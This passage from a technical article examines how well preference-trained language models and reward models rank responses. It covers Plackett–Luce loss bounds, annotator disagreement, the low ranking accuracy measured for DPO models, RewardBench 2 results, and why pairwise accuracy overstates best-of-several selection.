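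Near-duplicates test the assumption that the model can separate the responses. Mohri and Zhong built their synonym pairs with a Levenshtein distance below 0.1, which measures how many characters must change. Developers could add one such copy to each list. If the copy gets exactly the same score as the original, some stage of the Plackett–Luce loss is at least log 2, so the list contributes at least 1 to the average that bounds permutation error. If 30% of lists contain a tied pair, the bound is at least 0.3. In the sum over pairs, the tie affects only one of the 28 comparisons in a list of eight.

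### Several judges for each list

With only one ranking per list, a tester cannot distinguish a model's mistakes from disagreement among judges, which can be large. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. If a share η of annotators prefers one response, two random annotators agree with probability 1/2 + (2η − 1)²/2. An average agreement rate of 63% therefore means that (2η − 1)² averages 0.26, so the majority share averages at most 75.5%, and no model can match a randomly chosen annotator more often than that.

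Developers can also use repeated rankings to look for majority cycles and to estimate triangle-curl, which measures how far preferences depart from one score per response. Small panels produce some cycles by chance. Five judges who rank three responses at random create a majority cycle 6.9% of the time, so developers have to compare the observed rate with the rate expected from noise. A ranking forces each judge's answers into a consistent order, so developers need separate pairwise comparisons to find out whether individual judges are inconsistent.

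The data should also record which annotator gave each ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that pairwise data without annotator information is not enough to determine the ranking by average reward across users when there are at least two responses and two types of user. A small group may care much more about the outcome than the majority, and pooled votes do not show this.

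### Ties and partial rankings

Measuring accuracy requires a stated rule for tied scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit when two responses have equal scores, as do Wills and colleagues. Under this rule, a model that scores every response equally has 50% accuracy, but it would have 100% if ties counted as correct. The loss-based limits hold whichever rule is used, because the loss on a tie is at least log 2.

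When labels tie because judges consider two responses equally good, the simplest solution is to leave that comparison out and treat the list as partially ranked. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains on such lists by adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with the feedback. For example, if A, B and C have scores of log 4, log 2 and 0, and only "A over C" is known, three complete rankings agree with the feedback. Their probabilities add up to 0.8, so the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.223. Working through subsets of the responses gives the exact sum without listing every ranking.

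The list bound also holds for this loss. Suppose the feedback puts i above j, but the model scores j at least as high. Every qualifying ranking puts i above j, so the total probability of these rankings is at most the probability that i precedes j, which is at most 1/2. The loss is therefore at least log 2 whenever the model's order contradicts any recorded comparison. The frequency of such contradictions is at most the average loss divided by log 2, with the same coefficient as for complete rankings.

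### What the ranking measurements show

The best-known evidence that preference-trained models rank responses poorly comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models give the preferred response the higher probability. On most common preference datasets, tuned models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On AlpacaFarm pairs with several human ratings, four tuned models ranked 53% to 54% correctly with probabilities adjusted for length, and 40% to 42% without the adjustment.

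Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve on the same pairs. If a share α of raters prefers the winner, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the winner over the loser by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 4,800. For three of the four models, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β was 97% or 98% after length adjustment, so the limits of the training objective explain little of the shortfall.

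Their test on UltraFeedback directly measures permutation error at K = 4. Across 14 tuned and untuned models, ordering responses by probability matched the full ranking on 2.1% to 3.5% of lists with length adjustment and 1.2% to 1.8% without it. A random order would match 4.2% of the time. Length is one likely reason the models did worse than random, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities and judges often prefer them. Tied grades may be another, because a strict order cannot match a ranking with ties. Zephyr's match rate rose from 2.7% before DPO to 3.5% after it, but that difference is within sampling error for 1,000 lists.

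The same researchers then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. A theorem in the paper explains why. Let c be the log of the ratio of the loser's probability to the winner's under the reference model. The trained model gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, which is plausible for responses of several hundred tokens, the loss has to fall from its initial value of 0.693 to 0.127.

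These results do not contradict a consistency bound for DPO, because such a bound covers the order by log-ratio. Accuracy is higher when measured by score, with the DPO models of Mohri and Zhong ordering 72% to 77% of test pairs correctly on the broad splits. *AMaPO* treats accuracy by score and accuracy by probability as equivalent for most DPO-style methods, but for DPO itself they can differ whenever the reference model prefers the losing response.

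When raters are evenly split, Chen and colleagues count the pair as correct if the model's probabilities for the two responses differ by less than 0.01. Without length adjustment, a 100-token response in which each token has a 50% probability has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so almost every tied pair counts as correct. They exclude ties from the main AlpacaFarm results.

### Choosing the best of several responses

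Benchmarks for reward models increasingly use lists. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. This measures top-1 accuracy at K = 4 and ignores the order of the three incorrect responses, so a good result is no evidence about permutation error.

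The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well on it by scoring all correct answers above all incorrect ones, and by keeping the spread among the correct answers smaller than the gap to the incorrect ones. Ties is therefore useful for checking whether a margin shrinks for equally good responses, as it should.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the original paper, 84.1. Without Ties, its accuracy averaged 84.7% and ranged from 66.3% on precise instructions to 98.4% on staying on topic. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed the same model at 84.1 and Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B, which grades against written criteria, at 82.3. Another criteria-based method, in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), scored higher than a Skywork model on precise instructions (81.9% compared with 64.1%) but lower on safety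 (72.4% compared with 96.7%).

Averages from different papers are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, which reduces the test to 1,763 prompts. *VERA* (2026) scores Ties by whether the judge picks a correct response, ignoring the score gaps. It also averages each result over four rotations of the responses, which is sensible because judges that read all four together may favour a position.

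Pairwise accuracy can overstate how well a reward model chooses among responses. *RMGAP* (2026) tested the same models on pairs and on picking the best of several responses.

| Model | Pairs (%) | Best of several (%) | Pair accuracy squared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 42.1 | 41.8 |
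| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.9 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored by log-ratio | 55.4 | 31.1 | 30.7 |

For these five models, accuracy on lists is within half a percentage point of the square of accuracy on pairs, so a model that gets 70% of pairs right chooses the wrong response from a list about half the time. This relationship may not hold on other benchmarks.

### From a correct ranking to better text

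Because DPO scores are relative to the reference model, a correct ranking can still leave the worse response more likely, as in the earlier example. Both responses can also become less likely. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.10 under the reference model, and training lowers the better one to 0.02 and the worse one to 0.01. The better response has the higher score, but 17 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the list. The same can happen with longer lists, because dividing the probability of every listed response by ten leaves the Plackett–Luce loss unchanged.

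The order by probability is also correct only if the score gap between each pair of neighbours in the ranking exceeds β times the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the lower-ranked response. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves for its own training objective that, if the score gaps are positive, a small enough β makes this order correct for any finite bias of the reference model. A smaller β also moves the trained model further from the reference model, because the same score gap then requires a larger change in probabilities.

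The original reinforcement learning problem may not require changing the responses' order by probability. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) considers pairs for which the best policy in that problem still gives the rejected response more probability because it must stay close to the reference model. DPO's loss on a single label keeps pushing the policy towards the preferred response without limit, so DPO and RLHF target different policies.

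A model's ranking accuracy can also improve while its writing gets worse. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through DPO training and had GPT-4 compare its answers on 500 prompts with a baseline. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still going down during that stage, so a consistency bound would have become tighter.

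For reward models, the effect of ranking accuracy depends on how developers use the scores. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, and a model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it chose. They also trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With PPO, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying weak reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some with higher scores gave poor results because they were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts.

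If a reward model labels the lists, as in the online experiments of Wu and colleagues, the guarantee applies to the policy's agreement with that reward model. Suppose the policy disagrees with the reward model on 5% of pairs, and the reward model disagrees with people on 25%. The policy then disagrees with people on between 20% and 30% of pairs, and further training on the same labels may not reduce that rate.

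Such labels also make a bound look better than human labels would. A reward model that gives each response a fixed score always ranks the same list the same way, so the entropy is zero. It also never produces a cycle, so one score per response can fit every comparison. Developers who want a guarantee about people's preferences have to measure the loss and the ranking error on lists that people ranked.
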